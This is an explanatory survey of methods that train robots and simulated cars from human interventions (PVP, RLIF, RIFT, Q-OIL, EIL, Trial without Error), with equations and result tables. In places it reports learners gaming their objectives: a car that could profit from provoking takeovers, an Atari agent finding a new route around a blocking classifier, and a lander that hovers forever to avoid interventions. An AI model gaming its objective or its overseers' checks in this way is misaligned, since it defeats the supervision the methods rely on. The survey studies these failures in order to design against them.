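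A system can also ask for help when its progress stalls. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The arm asked when its results got worse or stopped improving, then had to wait before asking again. It reached 100% success using 13.2% of its allowance of questions, compared with 26.6% for an arm that asked at every opportunity. But an arm that asked at random also reached 100%, using 12.6%. The researchers attribute this to the task being easy, so that help is useful at almost any moment. The reduction therefore came from asking less often, and the experiment gives no evidence that the timing of the questions helped.

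### Proxy Value Propagation

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues first presented at NeurIPS in 2023, addresses both of their complaints about IWR. The person supervises as in human-gated DAgger, holding down a button to take control. PVP trains a value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ that scores actions by whether the person would want them. These scores are called proxy values because the car never receives a real reward and the scores don't estimate one.

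Two buffers hold the data. While the car drives itself, the novice buffer $\mathcal{B}_n$ stores the situation $s$, the car's action $a_n$ and the next situation $s'$. During takeovers, the human buffer $\mathcal{B}_h$ stores the situation, the person's action $a_h$, the action the car would have taken and the next situation.

Training pushes the value of the person's action towards $+1$ and the value of the overridden action towards $-1$:

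$$J^{\text{PV}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)\sim\mathcal{B}_h}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q_\theta(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big].$$

These labels cover only the takeovers. To spread them to the rest of the drive, PVP uses temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which the value of an action depends on the value of the situation it leads to. Normally the update also adds the reward for the step, but PVP leaves that out:

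$$J^{\text{TD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The average covers the steps in both buffers. The network $Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q_\theta$, which keeps the target from moving too quickly. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

Suppose that the person has shown the car how to pull away from a kerb, so that the best action there has a value of 1. With the discount $\gamma=0.99$ that Peng and colleagues use, an action that leads straight to that situation gets a value of 0.99, the one before it gets $0.99^2\approx0.98$, and so on back along the recorded drive:

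| Steps before the value of 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

At ten steps a second, a correction still has 0.61 of its full weight at the step five seconds before it, so the car also gets information about situations in which nobody touched the controls.

The formula spreads high values to earlier steps better than low ones, though. The update uses the value of the best action available in the next situation, so a $-1$ label has no effect on earlier steps once another action in that situation has a value of $+1$. Steering that took the car to the kerb can therefore get a value of nearly 1 if the person didn't step in at the time. PVP relies on supervisors to step in early enough to label the steering itself $-1$.

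Balanced sampling matters a great deal in practice. As the car improves, takeovers become rare, and a random sample of the data would contain hardly any. Peng and colleagues saw this effect in a car that sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, although its supervisor had demonstrated how to do so several times. The demonstrations were short, and the data contained far more routine driving. PVP therefore takes half of each training batch from each of its two buffers.

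The other is a deterministic learner. Many reinforcement learning systems add randomness to their actions to explore. Supervisors found a car that twitched randomly tiring to watch and hard to correct, so PVP always carries out the action its policy rates best.

### Why the labels are values and not rewards

Temporal-difference learning can't use a reward of $-1$ for an action the person overrides, because it requires the action's outcome and the car never carried the action out. Carrying it out to observe the outcome would mean steering into the kerb. The negative half of a seemingly simpler scheme, which gives the car $+1$ when the person acts and $-1$ when they override it, therefore doesn't work.

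This leaves only the positive half, which produces the reward hacking described in the first section. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to at most $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A car that drives so badly that the person always has to take over can receive 100, while a car that drives perfectly by itself receives nothing. That would explain why Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment failed, though they give no figures for it.

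PVP, by contrast, assigns the person's action a value of 1 whether the person or the car takes it. The car can get the full value by steering away from the kerb without help, and it gains nothing extra from minutes of human driving.

### What the experiments found

The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. One of the baselines was HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), an earlier method Peng helped develop. HACO also learns values from takeovers, but it keeps all its data in one buffer, lets the learner act randomly, and does not bound the values. People supervised the training with a keyboard, and the trained policies then drove alone on roads not used in training.

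| Method | Steps under human control | All training steps | Crashes in training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 39.0K | 51K | 56 | 0.045 |
| IWR | 35.8K | 45K | 52 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19.2K | 40K | 130 | 0.139 |
| PVP | 14.6K | 40K | 77 | 0.857 |

PVP needed the least human driving and produced by far the best driver. The two copying methods had fewer crashes in training, but their supervisors drove more than three-quarters of the time. The best ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which had access to the simulator's reward, came close to PVP's result with a success rate of 0.82. However, it took a million steps and about 2,760 crashes to get there, which would be unacceptable with a passenger on board.

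In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP again came first, with a success rate of 0.73. IWR reached 0.60, human-gated DAgger 0.47 and HACO 0.40. This time PVP didn't save effort compared with IWR, the better of the copying methods, since its supervisors drove for 6,600 of the 24,000 steps and IWR's for 5,700. The CARLA policies were trained and tested in the same town, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar roads.

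Peng and colleagues then removed parts of PVP to test which mattered. In MetaDrive, the success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220 without the temporal-difference update. In CARLA, it fell from 0.73 to 0.33 without balanced sampling, and also to 0.33 without the novice buffer. Randomising the learner lowered it to 0.20 and nearly doubled the amount of human driving. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP didn't help in either simulator.

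The squared errors in the loss matter as well. Multiplied out, the expression for one takeover is

$$Q(s,a_h)^2+Q(s,a_n)^2+2+2\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big).$$

The last term alone is close to the objective of Conservative Q-Learning, a method for learning from fixed recordings. This term rewards widening the gap between the two values without limit, and the squared terms limit that growth. Without the squared terms, PVP's success rate in CARLA was 0.27.

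A comparison of control devices suggests why limiting the values helps. People using a gamepad tend to push the stick all the way over, and unbounded values reinforce these extreme actions. After training with a gamepad, HACO completed none of its MetaDrive routes, while PVP completed 92%. With a steering wheel, HACO completed 36% and PVP completed 81%.

Five students, all with driving licences, also rated the experience of training each system. On a scale of 1 to 5, PVP scored 4.8 for doing what they intended, 4.8 for learning the task and 4.7 for being relaxing to supervise. IWR scored 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5. With only five raters, the small difference in the last score is weak evidence that PVP is more relaxing. HACO scored 2.3 for being relaxing, which is consistent with the supervisors' comments about twitchy cars.

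### How far to trust the numbers

Human supervisors are expensive, so Peng and colleagues repeated the human-supervised runs fewer times than the purely automatic ones. They report no spread for the competing human-supervised methods. They also tested each system at several points during training and reported the best result, which inflates every method's score, especially for erratic methods. A difference as large as 0.857 against 0.465 is probably real despite these problems, but 0.73 against 0.60 might not be.

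Results for the same method can vary greatly between studies. Human-gated DAgger scored 0.045 in the table above after 39,000 steps of human driving, but 0.61 after only 900 steps of demonstration when Cai and colleagues ran it in MetaDrive. Their expert was a trained neural network, which presumably steers the same way each time and is therefore much easier to copy than a person. Behaviour cloning shows a similar gap, with 0.073 from 30,000 human steps and 0.33 from 2,000 steps by the network. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but results with simulated experts clearly can't substitute for results with people.

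PVP also assumes a supervisor who is always attentive and always demonstrates the right action. Peng and colleagues show how training safety depends on this. The share of training steps that go against the person's wishes is at most

$$\kappa+\epsilon\psi.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the chance that the car does something bad and nobody stops it, $\epsilon$ is the person's own error rate, and $\psi$ is the share of steps that they control. In the previous section's invented example, the car drove badly in 5% of moments, so $\kappa$ is 0.5% if the driver catches 90% of those moments and 3% if they catch only 40%. The bound covers what happens during training and doesn't measure the damage to the finished policy, although Peng and colleagues say that poor demonstrations harm learning. PVP also isn't useful for tasks that a person can't demonstrate. All of these tests took place in simulators, but a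 later version, PVP4Real, runs on physical robots.

### Getting more out of each correction

Several successors try to reduce human work. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, observe that a car about to make a mistake will probably keep making it for the next few steps. Their system therefore predicts the car's path over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and draws it on the supervisor's screen. If the path ends in a crash, the supervisor takes over before the car gets there.

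One correction then counts several times. The system assumes that the person would prefer their action $a^+$ to the car's action $a^-$ in each of the first $L$ predicted positions as well as the present one. It trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on those pairs with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A second loss makes the policy copy what the person actually did.

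If $L$ is too small, the policy learns little about the dangerous positions ahead. If it is too large, the assumption fails, because the right way to steer now may be wrong half a second later. Four steps worked best in MetaDrive. With a simulated expert, the full method reached a success rate of 0.81, compared with 0.42 for copying alone and 0.04 for the preference loss alone, so the predictions can supplement demonstrations but not replace them. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assume that the person's correction is always the best one.

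The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), from Cai, Peng and Zhou's robot-gated paper, uses PVP's idea to decide when to ask for help. It reverses the signs of PVP's labels, because a high value now means that a person would step in. The expert's actions get $-1$, and the learner's get $+1$ wherever they differ too much from the expert's. Temporal-difference learning again spreads the values, so the system can ask for help before it makes the mistake. As the learner comes to act like the expert, fewer of its actions get $+1$ and it asks less often. The expert has to watch only the first two drives.

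With 2,000 steps of the expert's time, AIM reached a success rate of 0.82 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.62 for PVP and 0.58 for ThriftyDAgger. But PVP got only about 400 steps of demonstration, while AIM got about 1,900, because for human-gated methods Cai and colleagues counted every step that the expert watched. The result also doesn't test PVP's value learning, because they say they trained all the interactive methods' driving policies by copying, in order to compare only the timing of interventions. A version of AIM that labelled rewards instead of values reached only 0.61, which supports Peng and colleagues' choice of values, though this version failed less completely than their preliminary experiment did.

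*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned module to do much of the intervening that a person would otherwise do. The module detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress and steers it back to a more promising position.

### When corrections are not very good

All these methods assume that people's corrections are good. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and judging every action with a value function from a fully trained policy. The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. On average, a correcting action implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before.

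The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. By that measure, PVP's labels would often have been reversed. But the scores came from the trained policy's value function, which may undervalue good solutions that the policy doesn't use, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy grasps it from the right.

Participants in the study also tended to step in after the arm had made no progress for a while, whereas simulated supervisors such as the one in Luo and colleagues' work react to a single bad action. A rule based on recent progress predicted the participants' takeovers better than one based on the current action, although only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. The procedure may have encouraged this pattern, because it had participants intervene when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. People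 would be unlikely to wait for progress to stall when the danger is immediate, such as when a car is heading for a ditch.

Q-OIL's answer is to treat corrections as hints about where to explore. The robot gets a real reward for completing the task, plus a bonus $b$ for each step that the person controls. That looks like the reward that ruined PVP's preliminary experiment. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid the trap by training two value functions, whose targets are

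$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big],$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{person in control}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The policy follows $Q_{\text{opt}}$, so it favours the actions that people chose. But the value of the next situation comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which leaves out the bonus, so the policy isn't rewarded for behaving badly to make a person take over. With a single value function, the bonus also raised the value of the steps before each takeover, and the success rate fell as the bonus grew. With two value functions, the success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus also has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

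The table gives the savings these studies report. Q-OIL's savings are relative to a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying, and UniIntervene's are relative to HiL-SERL, which adds human corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method and task | Compared with | Human effort | Success rate | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning, driving | PVP | 2.9K steps against 4.9K, of 10K | 76% against 46% | Person |
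| AIM, finding a way through four rooms | ThriftyDAgger | 0.4K steps against 2K | 63% against 42% | Simulated |
| Q-OIL, putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | Reinforcement learning with copying | 18.1% of steps against 25.2% | 50% against 0% | Person |
| Q-OIL, pouring coffee beans | Reinforcement learning with copying | 10.7% of steps against 23.8% | 70% against 30% | Person |
| UniIntervene, five robot-arm tasks | HiL-SERL | 14.6% of steps against 34.3% | 88% against 81% | Person |

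The two Q-OIL rows and the UniIntervene row come from physical robots, though the coffee result rests on only ten test runs per method. Except for AIM's, these figures count only the time a person spends in control. Someone who watches a robot for an hour to correct it for ten minutes has still spent the full hour, and AIM is the only method in the table designed to let them look away.

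## Treating an intervention as a penalty to be avoided

People's corrections can be poor because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier. The driver was still right to step in, and the methods in this section learn mainly from that decision. They penalise the system when someone intervenes and train it to avoid the penalty, so the supervisor has to recognise bad behaviour but doesn't have to be good at the task.

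### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a program to learn by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe, which they define as anything the supervisor finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one.
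3. The learner gets a penalty in place of its usual reward.
4. The computer stores every proposal and whether the person blocked it. A classifier, the Blocker, learns to imitate these decisions and then replaces the person for good.

They tested the scheme on three Atari games, with catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A person supervised a slowed-down version of each game for about four and a half hours. Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes per game. When the person and then the Blocker supervised the learner, it caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and its death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

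Penalties worked less well without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty for a catastrophe larger than any reward the learner could earn afterwards, so that causing one would always lower its total reward. The learner still never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting, since a learner that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalties that taught it to do so. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices.

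The Pong learner trained only on its latest play. Later methods store old interventions and train on them again, which should reduce forgetting. But the Space Invaders learner also stored them, and it kept having catastrophes, as the Pong learner did, perhaps because its algorithm capped the penalty at the size of an ordinary reward.

The Blocker also had weaknesses. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the easy first level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another way, which was to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

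The scheme also needs a lot of human time. The total is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this gives $0.8\text{ s}\times166\times120$, or about 4.4 hours. A learner that already mostly avoided the forbidden zone would make about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. Interventions are therefore a slow source of data for a system that is already good, as a released product should be.

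### Treating silence as approval

The Atari learners still had the game's score to aim for. A robot that learns from its supervisor may have no such score, so Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the periods when the supervisor does nothing. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the supervisor considers some behaviour good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within those limits, and takes over as soon as it leaves them. The robot learns a function $Q$ that here measures cost, so lower values are better. Each recorded step puts a constraint on it:

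| Recorded step | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The robot is in control and no takeover follows soon | $Q(s,a)\le B$ |
| The robot is in control just before a takeover | $Q(s,a)>B$ |
| The person is in control | $Q(s,a)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

The threshold $B$ can be any fixed number, and training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. The designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps, about three metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead.

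A learner can provably get close to the best achievable performance at staying within the limits even without seeing the person's actions, so an emergency stop button provides enough information for that goal. A learner that only copies recoveries, as human-gated DAgger does, may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

In simulation, EIL needed less data than all the alternatives. On a real one-tenth-scale car, however, human-gated DAgger learned to take a sharp corner without collisions from less data than EIL. It needed 560 steps, 223 of them under expert control, while EIL needed 1,120, with 311 under expert control. But after 24 rounds of training, human-gated DAgger's steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to human-gated DAgger being trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from smooth, uninterrupted driving. The car comparison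 involved only one expert and one corner.

The best results in the simulation came from a moderately strict supervisor. A very strict one kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and a very lenient one hardly taught it anything.

### How RLIF works

RLIF, short for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, relies on interventions as its only source of reward. Luo and colleagues describe this loop:

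1. The robot starts with a few stored demonstrations, all with a reward of 0.
2. It acts, and the supervisor steps in whenever they see fit. They can control the robot for a few steps and hand it back, as often as they like.
3. The computer labels every transition, meaning a situation, the action taken there and the situation that followed:

$$r(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the person steps in at time } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

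4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on all the data, including the stretches under human control, and the loop repeats.

RLIF penalizes the last action before the takeover. The robot carried out that action, so RLIF avoids rewarding or punishing an action that the person overrode. Much of the data is off-policy, so step 4 needs an algorithm that can learn from actions the current policy would not choose. Luo and colleagues used an existing algorithm, RLPD, unchanged.

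Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to earlier decisions. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry and makes ten decisions a second. Five seconds, or 50 decisions, before the driver would slam on the brakes, the car can still slow down gently. With RLIF's discount factor of 0.99, carrying on has a value of $-0.99^{50}\approx-0.61$, while slowing down has a value of 0 if the driver then has no reason to step in. The car therefore learns to brake early, although the driver never demonstrated early braking.

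### RLIF's results with good and bad supervisors

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with four DAgger variants on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. They varied the simulated supervisor's skill at each task. The scores in the table are success rates for the pen task and percentages of a reference expert's score for the other two.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
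|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues claim that RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants. The nine ratios in the table do average about 2.3, but most of that advantage comes from the cases with poor supervisors. With the best supervisors, the ratio is between 0.97 and 1.26. Averaging each method's scores within a task before comparing them gives RLIF an advantage of 1.4 to 2.1 times.

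The poor supervisors did the task badly but could still judge the robot well. The walker's supervisors, including the one that scored 20, judged the robot with a value function learned from the data of an expert that scored 110. When Luo and colleagues used a value function learned from an expert that scored 10 instead, RLIF's score with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 34. That was still higher than the best DAgger variant's score of 20, but RLIF clearly depends on good judgement, which someone who can't do the task may lack when the mistakes are subtle.

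Random interventions give no information about the robot's behaviour, so RLIF's score of 104 with them on one of the hopper tasks is surprising. This is probably because only the robot's own actions can receive the $-1$ penalty, which makes the stored demonstrations and the supervisor's actions look better, so the robot learns to imitate them. Some of RLIF's success may therefore come from who was in control rather than from when the supervisor chose to step in. The results with random interventions also varied a lot between runs.

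RLIF also worked on a real robot arm that a person supervised with a 3D mouse. The arm learned from camera images to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. On another task, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

Luo and colleagues' theory compares the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

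$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\le\min\big\{V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\;V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_{\text{exp}}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the policy the supervisor acts with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy they judge by, $\delta$ is the margin by which the robot's action must be worse before they step in, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's action differs from theirs. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the gap to $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, so RLIF's bound is never worse, and it is better when the supervisor judges better than they act.

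The result holds only if the supervisor applies the intervention rule everywhere, applies it correctly more than half the time, and would not interrupt their own way of acting. It also assumes that the robot has found a policy that maximises the intervention reward. Even then, a lenient supervisor weakens the guarantee. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, a margin of 0.1 adds 5 to the possible loss and a margin of 1 adds 50, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

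As Deng and colleagues point out in a follow-up to UniIntervene, methods of this kind generally still let the person decide when to intervene, and people aren't consistent about it. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. RLIF would assign its $-1$ to quite different actions as a result, even though the robot's behaviour was identical.

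GAINS handles this by learning the range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. It then chooses actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. Zhang and colleagues report a 22% higher success rate than RLIF's. They also give the robot a reward of $+10$ for completing the task, which addresses a more basic weakness of learning from interventions alone.

### How a policy can avoid interventions and still fail

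Under RLIF, a policy that is never interrupted gets a total reward of 0, which is the maximum. The reward therefore can't distinguish between two policies that both avoid interventions, even if only one of them does the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a lunar lander game in which a simulated supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

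Kendall and colleagues trained a car to drive as far as possible before a human took over, so it could not succeed by standing still to avoid a takeover.

To analyse the problem, Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by its state-action visitation. This is the share of its time that the policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later moments counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

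The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the policy's intervention rate is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$\mathcal I(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

With finitely many situations and actions, the visitations that policies can produce form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners like a cut gemstone, but usually with many more dimensions. Minimising a weighted sum over a polytope is like finding where a gemstone touches the table it rests on. The weights determine which direction is down, and the lowest points form a corner, an edge or a larger flat part, each of which is called a face. The policies that minimise interventions are therefore exactly those whose visitations lie on one particular face.

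The size of that face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single corner, and a robot that avoids all interventions does the task perfectly. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation, the face contains almost every policy that avoids that action. For the lander's supervisor, the face includes both gentle landings and endless hovering.

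Avoiding interventions can also mean avoiding actions that nobody stops. For example, cutting a lander's engine high above the ground may not alarm the supervisor, but it may leave the craft unable to slow down in time.

Informativeness is how tightly the interventions narrow the remaining policies to those that do the task well. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in true reward $r^*$ between two policies on the face $\mathcal D_{\min}$:

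$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal D_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a).$$

A small difference means that the interventions are informative. If it is at most 0.01, every policy that avoids interventions is within 0.01 of the best such policy. A developer can't calculate the difference, because $r^*$ is unknown, but as a rough substitute they can ask what is the least useful thing the robot could do without anyone stopping it. In Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, the operator stepped in whenever the arm seemed to be performing badly, and would presumably have done so if it had just hung in the air. That may be why RLIF learned those tasks.

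### Adding a pull towards the prior policy

A learner needs another source of information to choose among the policies on the face. RLIF's underlying algorithm gives a small bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the policy's actions are. Once the policy avoids all interventions, only this bonus is left to maximise, and it is unrelated to the task. For the lander, the bonus may even have discouraged landing, since the supervisor tolerates fewer actions near the ground than high above it.

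Pronovost and colleagues propose using the prior policy $\pi_0$, which is the policy the robot had before learning from interventions, for example from copying demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\omega$ sets how strongly the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ pulls the new policy back towards the prior.

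An invented example with a single decision shows the difference. Suppose that the prior policy lands with probability 0.6, hovers with probability 0.1 and descends too fast with probability 0.3, and that the supervisor stops only the fast descent. The best policy under each method is then

$$\pi_{\text{entropy}}(a)\propto e^{-\phi(a)/\omega},\qquad \pi_{\text{RIFT}}(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

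When $\omega$ is small, fast descent practically disappears. Pure avoidance with an entropy bonus treats the remaining actions alike and gives each a probability of 0.5. RIFT keeps their original proportions, so landing gets $0.6/0.7\approx0.86$ and hovering gets $0.1/0.7\approx0.14$. Larger values of $\omega$ weaken the effect of the interventions:

| $\omega$ | Method | Landing | Hovering | Fast descent |
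|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Entropy bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | RIFT | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Entropy bonus | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1 | RIFT | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Entropy bonus | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 10 | RIFT | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At $\omega=10$, the entropy bonus raises the frequency of fast descents slightly above the prior policy's 0.30. By contrast, Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under RIFT's objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior, and has a lower one unless the prior's rate was already minimal.

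RIFT runs the policy until the supervisor presses the emergency stop or the run ends, assigns a reward of $-1$ to stopped steps and 0 to all others, and updates the policy with residual Q-learning. This technique adapts an existing policy to an additional reward without knowing the original reward, so the existing policy can come from imitation learning alone.

Although a stop ends the run, the algorithm must still count the value of the situation that would have followed. When Pronovost and colleagues treated a stop as the true end of the task, the lander learned to avoid stops even with no penalty, because ending early meant losing all later reward, and its success rate collapsed.

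### How RIFT performs

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on the lander and two simulated walking or running robots, with several prior policies and supervisors of varying strictness. RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF, most clearly when the prior was good and the interventions were uninformative. With highly informative interventions, RLIF also did well. In the lander game, they then made the supervisor slow or unreliable:

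| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Stops the craft 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops the craft 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stops 90% of good runs needlessly | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Stops 99% of good runs needlessly | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Missed stops do little harm to RIFT because they only make the average penalty smaller. Needless stops are worse because they end the run, so the learner gets no data from the rest of the flight. A delay of 32 steps hardly affects RIFT, which suggests that the prior supplies much of the information about how to land.

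But RIFT does more than reproduce the prior. When the supervisor also stopped some descents that were as fast as the expert's, the lander learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior. It sometimes circled back for another attempt after failing to land.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues' version is RIFT with $\omega$ set to 0, and the supervisor only presses a stop button, so this version has no human driving to learn from, as Luo and colleagues' robots did. All the supervisors were simulated. Training took 2.5 million steps, or nearly 70 hours of continuous supervision at ten decisions a second. RIFT would have to learn from far fewer interventions to be practical with people.

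### When the prior policy is wrong

RIFT needs a prior policy that contains useful information about the task. If the prior chooses all actions with equal probability, RIFT's objective is the same as RLIF's. Pronovost and colleagues also built a prior by training a policy from scratch on only the intervention penalty. This prior succeeded in almost half of its landings, and RIFT barely changed that success rate, because the prior contained no information that the interventions didn't already provide.

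A prior that favours the wrong surviving behaviour can make RIFT worse than pure avoidance. The lander in the invented example might start with a probability of 0.1 for landing, 0.6 for hovering and 0.3 for fast descent. With a small $\omega$, RIFT would then hover with probability 0.86 and land with probability 0.14, while the entropy bonus would make it land with probability 0.5. The proven improvement still holds, since interventions fall from 30% to almost none, but it doesn't guarantee that the craft lands. More data from the same supervisor wouldn't help, because the supervisor never stops a hovering craft.

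Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever the face contains more than one visitation, any rule for choosing one will be wrong for some possible task. A developer can shrink the face by asking the supervisor to stop the lander if it hovers too long. They can also add a reward for finishing the task, like the $+10$ that Zhang and colleagues use, so that staying in the air no longer scores as well as landing.

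## Robots that improve from interventions and outcomes in deployment

Several recent robots learn during deployment from a reward for finishing the task, combined with takeovers and demonstrations. Sirius, an earlier system for robot arms, learned without this reward. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023, *Robot Learning on the Job*) designed it so that a robot and an operator share the work from the first day, with the robot doing more of it over time.

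### Sirius

Sirius works in rounds:

1. The operator gives a small number of demonstrations, and the first policy learns to copy them.
2. The arm does its job with the current policy. The operator watches throughout and takes over with a 3D mouse when something goes wrong, for example when a gear gets stuck. Letting the mouse rest hands control back.
3. At the same time, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far.
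4. The new policy goes to the arm, the new recordings join the old ones, and the next round begins.

The training still copies recorded actions, but some count for more than others. Sirius sorts the data into four classes and gives each class $c$ the weight

$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

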